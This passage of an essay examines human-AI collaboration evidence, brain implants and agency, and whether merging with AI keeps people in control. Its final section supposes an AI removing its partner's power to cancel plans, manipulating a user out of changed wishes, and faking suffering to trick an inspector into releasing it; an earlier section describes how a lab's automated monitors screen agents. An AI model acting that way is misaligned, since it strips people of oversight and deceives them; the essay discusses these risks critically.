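| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A person who accepted every AI suggestion about the hotel reviews would have scored 73%. The participants scored 69%, so for every 100 reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This hypothesis fits both rows of the table.

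If this is right, it would be bad news for a merger. A faster connection would deliver the AI's suggestion sooner, but the person judging hotel reviews would still have to know when to reject it. Showing people how confident the AI was or explaining its answer also didn't help significantly across the 106 experiments.

The losses came mainly from decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. When people had to create something, such as a text or a picture, the hybrid did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been chance. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the hybrids, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task from the start, so the experiments mostly tested people as supervisors. They also left out tasks that neither could do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable.

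### The same test with newer AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents search for new studies, read them and extract the numbers, so the analysis can keep growing. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection.

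Hybrids again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.35. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 isn't good evidence that people are becoming more of a hindrance, because the tasks and participants were different and the margins of error overlap. The shortfall also shrinks to 0.20 without eight unusual experiments.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain for other reasons too. Only 54 of the experiments tested the AI by itself, since most were designed to find out whether AI helps people. Picking the better of two scores after the fact also exaggerates the shortfall a little, because the higher score is sometimes higher by luck. The agents that read the papers can also make mistakes. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

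The newer collection of experiments gives more support to dividing the work. Hybrids did better against both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers warn that those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result makes sense, because a person who writes the opening of a speech and leaves the statistics to the AI can't introduce errors into the statistics.

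The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used models that were out of date by late 2026. With better models, more tasks would resemble the hotel reviews, where AI did better alone than with a person, and fewer would resemble the birds, where the two did better together.

### Being different can help

A person who is worse than an AI at a task can still be useful if they make different mistakes. Peer review is a good place to look for this, because journals want reviewers who catch different problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports 45 scientists' assessments of human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals.

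Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped more than the human reviewers' did. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together identified most of the passages that a human panel criticised, but made only about half of the panel's specific criticisms.

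An editor who has three AI reviewers and wants new criticisms would therefore gain more from adding a person than from adding a fourth AI. Henrich makes the same point about a million identical copies repeating one mistake. The person's advantage could shrink if developers learn to build AI systems that differ more from one another. Merging human minds with AI might weaken it sooner, because a reviewer whose first impression of a paper already includes the AI's opinion has less of her own to add.

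### Chess teams

Chess has a longer history of people working with machines than any experiment does. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a program during the game. Online tournaments later allowed any mix of players and machines, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won one against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their win to their method of working with the machines.

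Good players could add something then because programs had blind spots. A person could run several programs, notice a position where they disagreed, and make them look further ahead there. She only had to know where more calculation would help, even if the programs calculated better than she did.

It is hard to say when people stopped helping chess programs play better. Teams of people and programs still won more games than programs playing alone at a tournament in 2014. Programs have improved a great deal since. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind unveiled in 2017, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and think about a move for days, nearly all games between the best players now end in a draw. That leaves a person very little room to improve on the machine, though it also makes any small improvement hard to detect.

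The human contribution to chess teams of people and machines probably faded during the 2010s, but no controlled experiment has established when. People who cite these teams today as proof that humans and machines together beat machines alone are relying on results with old programs.

Chess is also an unusually hard case for people because the goal is fixed and everything relevant is on the board. In most jobs, a person can contribute by knowing things that aren't laid out in the task, such as what the client really wants.

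### Who reads what the AI writes?

Software companies have gone further than most in handing work to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

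The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the changes got larger, so people weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. By that stricter method, AI raised output about one and a half times at the level of use in April 2026. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

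Reading did not speed up in the same way. The number of pull requests in the whole company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only one and a half times. This is the bottleneck from the engineer and her bridge, and the company mostly went round it:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
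| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that took effect or failed without any person reviewing them grew about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number that people reviewed more than doubled.

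Engineers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Perhaps many human reviews had never caught much. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, and the researchers could not measure outages or how hard the program had become to maintain. Some of that damage takes years to appear. Other firms may also see smaller gains, because this company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on what engineers could spend on it.

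Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same developer. A typical remaining reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, so the extra pull requests were reviewed less carefully.

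### How much direction do research agents need?

AI developers use their own systems to do AI research, so their employees' work shows what people still add when they work with the strongest models. The figures on this work come from the companies themselves, which have commercial reasons to look advanced and political reasons to look in control.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. The agents still needed help, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level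 planning, and people decided which ideas to pursue and which systems to release.

OpenAI doesn't break interventions down by type, so one could be anything from rescuing a failed experiment to mentioning where a file is. The low share of planning may mean that agents plan badly, or that researchers like planning and keep it for themselves.

Eleven days later, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the company's AI research and development was fully autonomous, but Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of it in August 2026,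 up from less than 1% in February. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

People who supervise AI can end up reading very little of its work. On Anthropic's main internal platform, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, examined those more closely, and passed about 50 of them to people. Staff presumably noticed other problems during their own work, but at this scale AI did most of the checking, as at the software company.

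An earlier Anthropic risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought the survey showed little because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The September figures come from work records instead, which avoids some of those problems. Anthropic still did the classifying itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

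Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. Its researchers took sessions in which a person had made a wrong turn, showed the model everything up to that point and asked for the next step. Its Mythos Preview model improved on the person's choice 64% of the time. This suggests that a model could catch many of a researcher's mistakes. It doesn't show that the model is a better researcher than the person, because the test left out the times when the person was right and the model would have chosen a worse step.

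### Does relying on AI weaken unaided skill?

A person can correct an AI only if she knows enough to see that it is wrong. If working with AI erodes that knowledge, human-AI hybrids could lose the human contribution they depend on.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot that simply answered their questions, some with a version that gave hints its designers had prepared with teachers, and the rest without AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. In a later exam taken without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints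 largely prevented this drop.

The experiment is strong evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. It is weaker evidence on whether an experienced engineer would lose a skill she already has. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their figures can't settle this either, because they leave out long-term effects on skill. But if trainees let AI do the exercises, there may be few people in twenty years who can tell when it has made a mistake.

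Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, think the danger is handing over work without deciding which parts a person should keep. They propose that people keep the goals, the values and the interpretation of context, while AI finds patterns and combines information. The student experiment gives this some support, since the same underlying model did harm or very little harm depending on how it responded. But the hints worked by making students do the thinking, and a company paying for finished work might not want to wait for people to do that.

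A merger would make the problem harder to notice. The students found out what they could do without AI when they took the exam. Someone with a permanent AI module might never have to work without it, and if its answers felt like her own thoughts, she would have no reason to suspect that she couldn't produce them herself.

### Goals, context and correction

What people contribute today seems to depend on three things, and better AI threatens them to different degrees.

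Of the things people add, the choice of goals is the safest from replacement by AI. A woman who wants a house by the sea doesn't have to be better than an AI at wanting it. In the software company and the AI laboratories, people still decided what the work was for. But some of what looks like choosing goals is a skill, such as picking a promising research question, and an AI could become better at it than the person who now does it.

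Context is a less lasting contribution. An engineer may know that a customer will leave if a certain button moves, and an agent may need her to mention it. Once she has written it down, any agent can use it. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. People will still know things that aren't recorded, particularly about one another, but probably fewer than they do now.

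People have lost the most ground in correcting AI's work. They improve on an AI when they are better at the task or make different mistakes, but the hotel reviews show that they can make the results worse when neither is true. They also have less time to make corrections. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review had become the bottleneck there too.

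When people correct AI's work poorly, they lose control as well as relevance. A reviewer who approves a change without comment could have refused it, so her formal authority is unchanged. But the outcome depends on her wishes only if she notices something she would object to, and she now has twice as many changes to review.

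## Do people with brain implants remain the authors of what they do?

An engineer who approves an AI's change to a program knows that the AI wrote it. Someone whose brain signals are processed by software may find it harder to tell which part of an action came from her. Implant users are best placed to say whether this happens, but there are few of them, and nearly all are paralysed or seriously ill.

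### What an implant gives back

A lake accident in 2016 left Noland Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down. For eight years he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. "I just draw in resources," he says in Ashlee Vance's cover story for LIFE Magazine, "and give nothing out." He was the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, which lets him move a cursor without the stick. The company's first British patient, who has motor neurone disease, moved a cursor the day after his operation, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

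Casey Harrell, the man described earlier who uses a speech implant at home, has ALS, and other people find his own speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that coordinates speech. A researcher quoted by UC Davis Health (2026) says Harrell sometimes used the system for 12 hours straight. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports that he spent more than 3,800 hours in almost 23 months on conversations, video calls, email and text messages. That averages over five hours a day, even though researchers had to set the system up for him in person during the first 280 days.

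These people gained control. Before the implant, Harrell could convey little of what he wanted to say. Even if software now supplies some of his words, he may still be far more the author of his conversations than he was without it. The published accounts probably lean towards success, because hospitals and companies have little reason to publicise disappointed patients. But it doesn't take a large trial to show that a man who can talk to his family again has regained some control.

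### How researchers measure the feeling of control

According to one influential theory, the sense of agency comes from comparing what the brain predicts with what happens. When someone reaches for a light switch, her brain predicts what she will feel and see. If the prediction comes true, the action feels like hers. If the light comes on before she touches the switch, she suspects that someone else turned it on.

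The simplest way to measure the feeling is to ask people whether they caused something or how much control they felt. The editorial *Hybrid brain-robot interfaces for enhancing mobility* notes that research on people and robots still relies mostly on questionnaires. Researchers can learn more by altering the feedback so that a person who tries to do one thing sees or feels another.

The perceived timing of a movement is a less direct measure of the sense of agency. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which a paralysed man watched a dot go round a clock face and reported where it was when his hand moved. Sometimes he triggered the movement through an implant, and sometimes a machine moved his hand at random. He judged the movements to have happened earlier than they did,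 by about 500 milliseconds when he triggered them and 380 when the machine did, so his own actions seemed closer to his decision to act.

A test like this avoids the risk that someone says yes to please the researcher. But it measures the feeling only indirectly, and the man's estimates varied a lot, so a gap of about a tenth of a second is weak evidence about any single movement.

### When the hand does the opposite

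The same man had already taken part in the most detailed experiment on how it feels to act through an implant, which Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues reported in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (2022). By then he had used his implant for two years. He had damaged his spinal cord at the neck and could not move his hands. An array of 96 electrodes in his motor cortex recorded activity as he tried to move, and a decoder identified whether he was trying to open his hand, close it, stretch his thumb or bend it. Electrodes on his forearm then stimulated the muscles so that his own hand made the movement.

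On half of the trials, the researchers reversed the result. He tried to open his hand, the decoder correctly registered the attempt, and the hand closed. After each of the more than 800 trials, they asked him whether he had generated the movement and how confident he was on a scale from 0 to 100.

In one version he could only see the result, on a virtual arm that covered his real one. He claimed as his own 94% of the movements that matched his attempt and 5% of those that did the opposite. In another version he could feel his hand move but not see it, and the figures were 98% and 9%. So when the evidence was consistent, his sense of agency was a good guide to whether the system had done what he wanted.

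The third version combined sight and touch, and sometimes set them against each other:

| What he saw | What his real hand did | Trials on which he said the movement was his |
|---|---|---|
| The movement he attempted | The movement he attempted | 100% |
| The opposite | The movement he attempted | 69% |
| The movement he attempted | The opposite | 52% |
| The opposite | The opposite | 8% |

When the picture showed the movement he intended but his hand did the reverse, he still said the movement was his about half the time. He said the movement was not his in nearly a third of the cases where his hand moved as he intended but the picture was wrong. His average confidence fell from 84 when everything matched to between 55 and 59 when sight and touch disagreed.

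Recordings from his motor cortex suggest how this happens. Before the hand moved, the pattern of activity depended on what he was trying to do. Within about a fifth of a second after he felt the hand move, it began to depend more on what the hand had done. If he tried to open the hand and the device closed it, the activity came to resemble the activity of trying to close it. The decoder was still reading those neurons, so the activity it read now gave less evidence for the movement he had intended and more for the opposite one.

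This suggests that a brain signal does not always give a machine an uncontaminated record of what a person wants. When the device moved the man's hand the wrong way, it produced brain activity that looked like a wish to move it that way. He had not changed his mind, since he still disowned over 90% of such movements when he had no misleading picture to go by. But a decoder that kept adjusting to his signals, with no other way to check what he wanted, could learn to treat unwanted movements as intended.

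Serino and colleagues also looked for the sense of agency itself in the recordings, separately from the effects of the feedback. They found a trace, but it accounted for at most 3% of the variation in his answers. Bertoni and colleagues later reanalyzed the 210 trials in which sight and touch had conflicted. The motor cortex has a slow rhythm, which in this man repeated about eight times a second. Its position in the cycle a quarter of a second before the hand moved helped predict whether he would claim the movement as his own. Something that helped predict his answer was therefore present before he had any feedback to judge. This is a correlation, so it can't show that the rhythm caused the feeling.

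All of this comes from one unusually practised man, and electrical stimulation doesn't feel like an ordinary movement. Still, experiments in which able-bodied people control a device through electrodes on the scalp broadly agree with it. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) taught volunteers to move a robotic hand by imagining movements. Those with less control over the hand felt less agency over its movements. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that mismatched feedback usually weakens the sense of agency, but that it could stay high when the altered feedback corrected an action the person had controlled badly. People are less ready to notice interference when it improves what they are doing.

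### A copilot that guesses the target

Shared control is meant to correct badly controlled actions. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, published in 2025 by Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), describes a system that needs no surgery. The user wears a cap of electrodes, and a decoder turns the faint brain signals into a direction of movement. A second AI system, the copilot, estimates what the user is trying to reach and helps them reach it.

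If the cursor drifts up and a little to the right, the decoder's signal alone doesn't show whether the user wants the target at the top or the one in the top right corner. Hart (2025), in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, reports that the copilot also uses the recent history of the user's control, information about how the task works and, for a robotic arm, a video feed of the surroundings. Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer who wasn't involved, explains in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that software can help with the movements because they are usually much the same once the goal is known.

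UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study of four participants, three able-bodied and one paralysed from the waist down. In the first task, they had to move a cursor to each of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that with the copilot, the able-bodied participants reached targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast.

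In the second task they used a robotic arm to move blocks on a table. The copilot took over whenever the arm came within an inch (2.54 centimetres) of a block or a target, and did the picking up or putting down by itself. The study's supplement gives the number of attempts at moving a single block that succeeded:

| | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
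| First able-bodied participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second able-bodied participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third able-bodied participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

An attempt ended as soon as the participant put a block down anywhere, so participants could not correct a mistake. The paralysed man did much better on a longer task, in which he had to move four blocks in a set order but could correct mistakes. The review reports a 93% success rate for him on this task with the copilot. He needed about six and a half minutes, and could not do it without help.

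The copilot increased his control. He could not move the blocks without it, but with it the right block often ended up in the right place because he wanted it there. He had no say in how the gripper closed, but most people never think about how their own fingers close round a cup.

The harder case is a wrong guess by the copilot. In an early version of the block task, the copilot compared nearby objects by their distance and by how well they matched the direction in which the man was steering. Once, the arm picked up a different block from the one he needed next. He could see that mistake, but a wrong guess would be less obvious on a screen, where the cursor would only drift to one side. The user couldn't tell from the screen whether the copilot had picked the wrong target, the decoder had misread his brain signals, or his attention had slipped. If he blamed himself, he might concentrate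 harder on the right target. That would help if the decoder was at fault, but it might not overcome a copilot that was steadily pulling the cursor the other way.

Designers can reduce this problem by making the software intervene less often. *Shared Autonomy for Neurally Controlled Systems*, a thesis on AI copilots, warns that a fixed amount of assistance can override what the user intends. It proposes a copilot that estimates how good the user's next action would be and intervenes only when it estimates that its own would be better. This leaves the user in charge whenever he is doing well, but the copilot's estimates determine when that is.

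Some users would accept slower results to do more of the action themselves. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred more control, even though highly autonomous systems outperformed direct control through a brain interface. Someone using a robotic arm to eat may want to guide the movement himself as well as get the food into his mouth.

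The UCLA results are also preliminary. Fernández points out that the study had one patient, no control group, and no tasks taken from daily life. Two other people with paraplegia came for a day of tests, but the cap picked up too little from their attempts to move their legs, so the figures leave out the people for whom the method worked worst.

### Whose sentence is it?

Software that helps someone speak has far more room to change what he does than software that helps him reach for one of a few blocks, because he could be trying to say almost anything. The least intrusive kind is the language model in a speech decoder, which might only determine whether Harrell attempted "bear" or "pear".

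Harrell can rate each sentence and correct it with a cursor. According to NIH, he rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct, which leaves about 38,000 that were not. He caught those because he knew what he had been trying to say. His authorship depends at least as much on checking each sentence against what he meant as on the decoder's accuracy.

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, uses AI in a way that makes the comparison harder. He has ALS and can't speak, and typing with a cursor is too slow for him to keep up with conversation. In Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, he describes an app that listens to the conversation and suggests things for him to say. "It is not perfect, but it keeps me in the conversation," he said. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested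 a bouquet of carrots. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, writes the suggestions, and an AI copy of Smith's old voice speaks the one he picks.

Smith has also used Grok to draft replies on the social network X, where he posted "I am typing this with my brain." Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, objects that using Grok this way blurs the line between what Smith means to say and what Grok suggests.

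Politicians read out speeches that other people wrote, and nobody thinks this means the speechwriters control them. A politician can send a draft back, and so can Smith. But he can't easily reply at the speed of conversation with something that wasn't on the list. If he is annoyed and all the options are cheerful, he can pick a cheerful remark, stay silent, or type his own reply, which will arrive after the subject has changed. He controls which option his friends hear, but has much less control over what the options are. His friends also hear the remark in his voice, so they can't tell from the sound who wrote it.

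The AI agent that Neuralink's engineers showed in October 2026 goes further, because it carries out tasks by itself. According to Tesla Mag, it is also based on Grok and was one of eight functions the engineers prototyped during three days at the home of a man who has lost his speech. The man thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and the agent does the task on his computer. Another prototype detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button to start and stop the recording. Neuralink published no speed or accuracy figures for either prototype.

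The button was a nuisance for a man who can hardly move, but it also showed whether he was rehearsing a remark or making it. Without a button, the software has to infer that too. A wrong word in conversation is easy to take back, but mistakes matter more when he is instructing an agent, which may act on a misread task and send an email before he sees what it is doing. The engineers also tested quicker ways to correct errors and an optional message telling people on the phone that the caller uses a communication aid.

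### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

In the examples so far, the user already had an opinion and the software expressed it well or badly. Its suggestions might also change the opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others had an assistant that offered to continue their sentences. Those with the assistant weren't told that the researchers had set it to argue for one side.

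People whose assistant favoured social media were more likely to write in favour of it, and those with the critical assistant were more likely to write against it. Their own stated views had moved in the same direction when they answered a survey afterwards without the assistant, which suggests that they hadn't just accepted its suggestions because they were in a hurry. Most had not noticed that the assistant was biased.

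In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two further experiments, on subjects that included standardised testing in schools and the death penalty. Warning people about the bias didn't prevent it. The two groups of researchers overlap, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent team would provide, and neither study can show whether the new opinions last. The shift raises a concern about agency that changing your mind after talking to friends doesn't, because the participants didn't know anyone was trying to persuade them, and the words that persuaded them seemed to be partly their own.

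None of the participants had an implant. They typed at ordinary keyboards and could easily have ignored every suggestion. Ignoring suggestions is harder for Smith, because he would have to say much less. That might make him more susceptible to the effect, or he might be less susceptible because he knows very well which remarks came from Grok. Nobody has run the experiment with implant users, and it would be hard to do because there are so few of them.

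Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that the law should treat an AI that interprets brain signals as it treats a doctor or a lawyer, with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the user. They reason that the user can't easily observe how the system reads her signals, so she would struggle to notice if it steered her for somebody else's benefit. They concede that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts. The proposal would deal with a company that slants its suggestions for profit, but it would do less about an unintended slant, which even a loyal system could have.

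### Implants that warn and implants that stimulate

Some implants only advise the patient. In a first-of-its-kind trial in Australia, 15 people with severe epilepsy received electrodes that monitored their brain activity, and they carried a small device that lit up when a seizure was likely. Patients then decided how to respond, for example by taking medicine or staying at home. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2019) interviewed six of them for *Embodiment and Estrangement*.

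Some patients felt more confident and came to regard the device as part of themselves. Another felt that it had taken away control, and became depressed because the warnings were a constant reminder of being ill. The device never acted for anyone, and it gave all of them the same kind of information, so its design alone can't explain why they reacted so differently.

Rita Leggett was one of those who flourished. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) tell her story in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*. She felt that she and her brain implant had become one, and that it let her live without fear of the next seizure. While it worked, she had more control over her days than ever before. Then the company that made it ran out of money. She had to have it removed even though she wanted to keep it, and she grieved for it afterwards.

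Deep brain stimulation can change a patient's wishes, and anyone judging whether the patient is in control would rely on those wishes. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease. With the stimulator on, he could move well but became manic, and drugs did not control the mania. With it off, he could think clearly about his situation but was so disabled that he would have needed a nursing home. His doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

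Asking the man with the stimulator off seems right, because he could then weigh both lives. But he was choosing for a time when the stimulator would be on and he would want different things. If he had asked for a stronger current while manic, his doctors would have had reason to refuse, even if he felt certain. Control depends on a person's considered wishes, and the device determined whether he could form them.

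Researchers disagree about how often stimulation changes people this much. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) followed 29 Parkinson's patients for *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* and found that although the patients could move much better after surgery, many struggled with their marriages, their work or a feeling of no longer being themselves. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reply in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* that a large ethical literature rests on few cases and provides little evidence of how common the changes are. It's also hard to separate the effects of stimulation from other causes. Parkinson's itself affects mood, its drugs can make people impulsive, and doctors usually cut the dose after surgery. A marriage that had adapted to a husband's illness may also suffer when he can suddenly walk again, even if his personality hasn't changed.

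The Dutch case is hard to explain away like that, because the doctors could turn the mania on and off. It shows that a current in the brain can cause mania, but not how likely that is.

### How far a few patients can take the argument

The same is true of the man whose hand did the opposite. He claimed some movements that went against his intention as his own and disowned others that carried it out, which is enough to prove that a person's feeling of control can differ from their actual control. But with only one participant, we can't tell how often this happens to people using implants at home, where nobody is reversing their movements on purpose.

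Patients are also an odd group to use for predicting how a merger would affect healthy people. Someone who can't move or speak has a great deal to gain from imperfect help, but the same software could leave a healthy person with less control than she had before, because she already controls her hands and chooses her own words.

The AI in these cases was also limited. The copilot chose among a handful of blocks, and Grok offered remarks about presents. The user could usually see the result within seconds and knew enough to judge it. Harrell could reject a sentence because he had one of his own to compare it with. If a far more capable AI offered him a plan for the next ten years of his life, he might have nothing to compare it with.

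## Who would steer a merged mind whose AI part is the more capable?

If a person merged with a far more capable AI, it would do much of the planning, and she might be unable to judge its plans. Whether she still steered would depend on the AI's goals and how much of each decision it left to her.

### A merger needs an AI that is already aligned

Carl Shulman, who looked into brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that BCIs could produce a safe AI. A commenter on niplav's essay quotes him as saying that the idea "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous".

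There is a strong argument against merging as a substitute for alignment, because an AI that pursues what its user wants can do so through a keyboard, and merging would only give an AI with other goals a connection to his brain. But alignment may come in degrees. An AI could pursue roughly what its user wants and still often misjudge him, and a closer link might help him correct it. niplav suggests that a person with a BCI might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and object to a bad idea before it becomes a plan. That would help if he could keep up and if the AI accepted his objections, though an AI that reliably accepts objections is already aligned in an important respect.

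Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, says that enhancement would let people keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a few weeks or months at most, and that hybrids would become "basically AI systems". He thinks enhancement could still help if it came early and led to better decisions, such as decisions about how to align the first AGI. Brain-computer interfaces might therefore be useful before AI overtakes people, even if merging could not protect anyone afterwards.

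None of this is an objection to merging out of curiosity or ambition. Shulman points out that an aligned AGI could later provide a merger for anyone who still wanted one.

### Why an AI might remove its human partner

Suppose a merged man's AI manages his savings, and its only goal is to make them grow. Its best plan would earn £100,000, but there is a one-in-five chance that he will cancel the plan and earn nothing. While he can cancel, the plan is worth on average:

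0.8 × £100,000 + 0.2 × £0 = £80,000

If he couldn't cancel, it would be worth the full £100,000, so the AI has a reason to spend up to £20,000 of his money on removing his ability to cancel. niplav calls removing the human a convergent strategy, meaning one that serves almost any goal, like resisting the off switch in Russell's coffee robot example.

The AI could take control without harming the man, by finishing its trades before he woke up or describing them so tediously that he stopped reading. It might even have good reasons to keep him, because he owns the bank account, can sign a lease, and has friends who trust him, though it would suit the AI best if he never objected.

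The ability to write to his brain would make such a partner easier to get. People have lied to one another for as long as they have had language, so they have some practice in doubting what they hear. niplav doubts that the brain has a comparable defence against signals that reach its neurons directly. Designers could restrict the device to a few bits and a few brain regions, but the regions affect one another, so the restriction might not contain the effects. It would also make the link less useful. Nobody can write thoughts into a brain today, but the danger would grow as future devices gained that ability, which is also what would make a merger worthwhile.

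Even without writing to the brain, an AI could mislead someone who was inspecting it. niplav imagines a person who studies an AI's inner workings with software that displays them. If the AI knew enough about the software and about human psychology, it could change its own workings so that the display suggested the AI was suffering from its confinement. The person might then release it out of pity. Merging doesn't solve this problem, which an engineer without an implant could also face.

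Musk's comparison of the AI to a third layer of the brain leaves out this conflict. As niplav points out, the limbic system is not a smarter planner whose goals differ from the cortex's. A dieter may give in to hunger and eat cake, but hunger doesn't plan ahead to undermine his diet the next day. The limbic system and cortex also evolved together and die together, while an AI running on distant computers could keep running after the person dies.

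In a merger, the human brain would probably be the less capable layer. *We have to Upgrade*, the essay Shulman was answering, suggests that people might become "something like the amygdala" of a larger mind. The amygdala is a small part of the brain that matters for fear, and it can have great influence, as when someone panics. The cortex can't remove the amygdala or replace it with a copy, but an AI that could predict its human partner's reactions well enough might do without the person.

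### An AI without fixed goals

The man's AI had a reason to stop him from interfering because it pursued a single outcome as far as it could. niplav calls such a system a maximizer and allows that merging with an AI that isn't one might be safe. In 2021 nobody had worked out exactly what that other kind of AI would be, and niplav regarded this as an open problem.

An AI part with no goals about the future is easy to imagine informally. A translation module that turns a contract into French and then stops has no goal that would be served by preventing its user from reading the result. If she tells it to stop halfway, it stops, because continuing wouldn't serve a goal either. Plenty of useful software works like this, and a merged mind might contain dozens of such modules, none with a goal that getting rid of her would serve.

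But supporters want a merger to do much more. An AI that helps someone run her life has to remember what she was trying to do last year and work towards it next year, which is hard without something like lasting goals. Those goals could cause trouble even if she chose them. Suppose a woman of 30 tells her AI to make sure she retires rich, and at 45 she decides she would rather teach. If the AI still treats her first instruction as its goal, it has a reason to talk her out of teaching.

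An AI wouldn't necessarily have a reason to remove its human partner, but to avoid having one, it would need to keep serving her latest considered wishes for decades, including any wish to stop. Building such an AI is a demanding version of the alignment problem, which the merger was supposed to make it unnecessary to solve.

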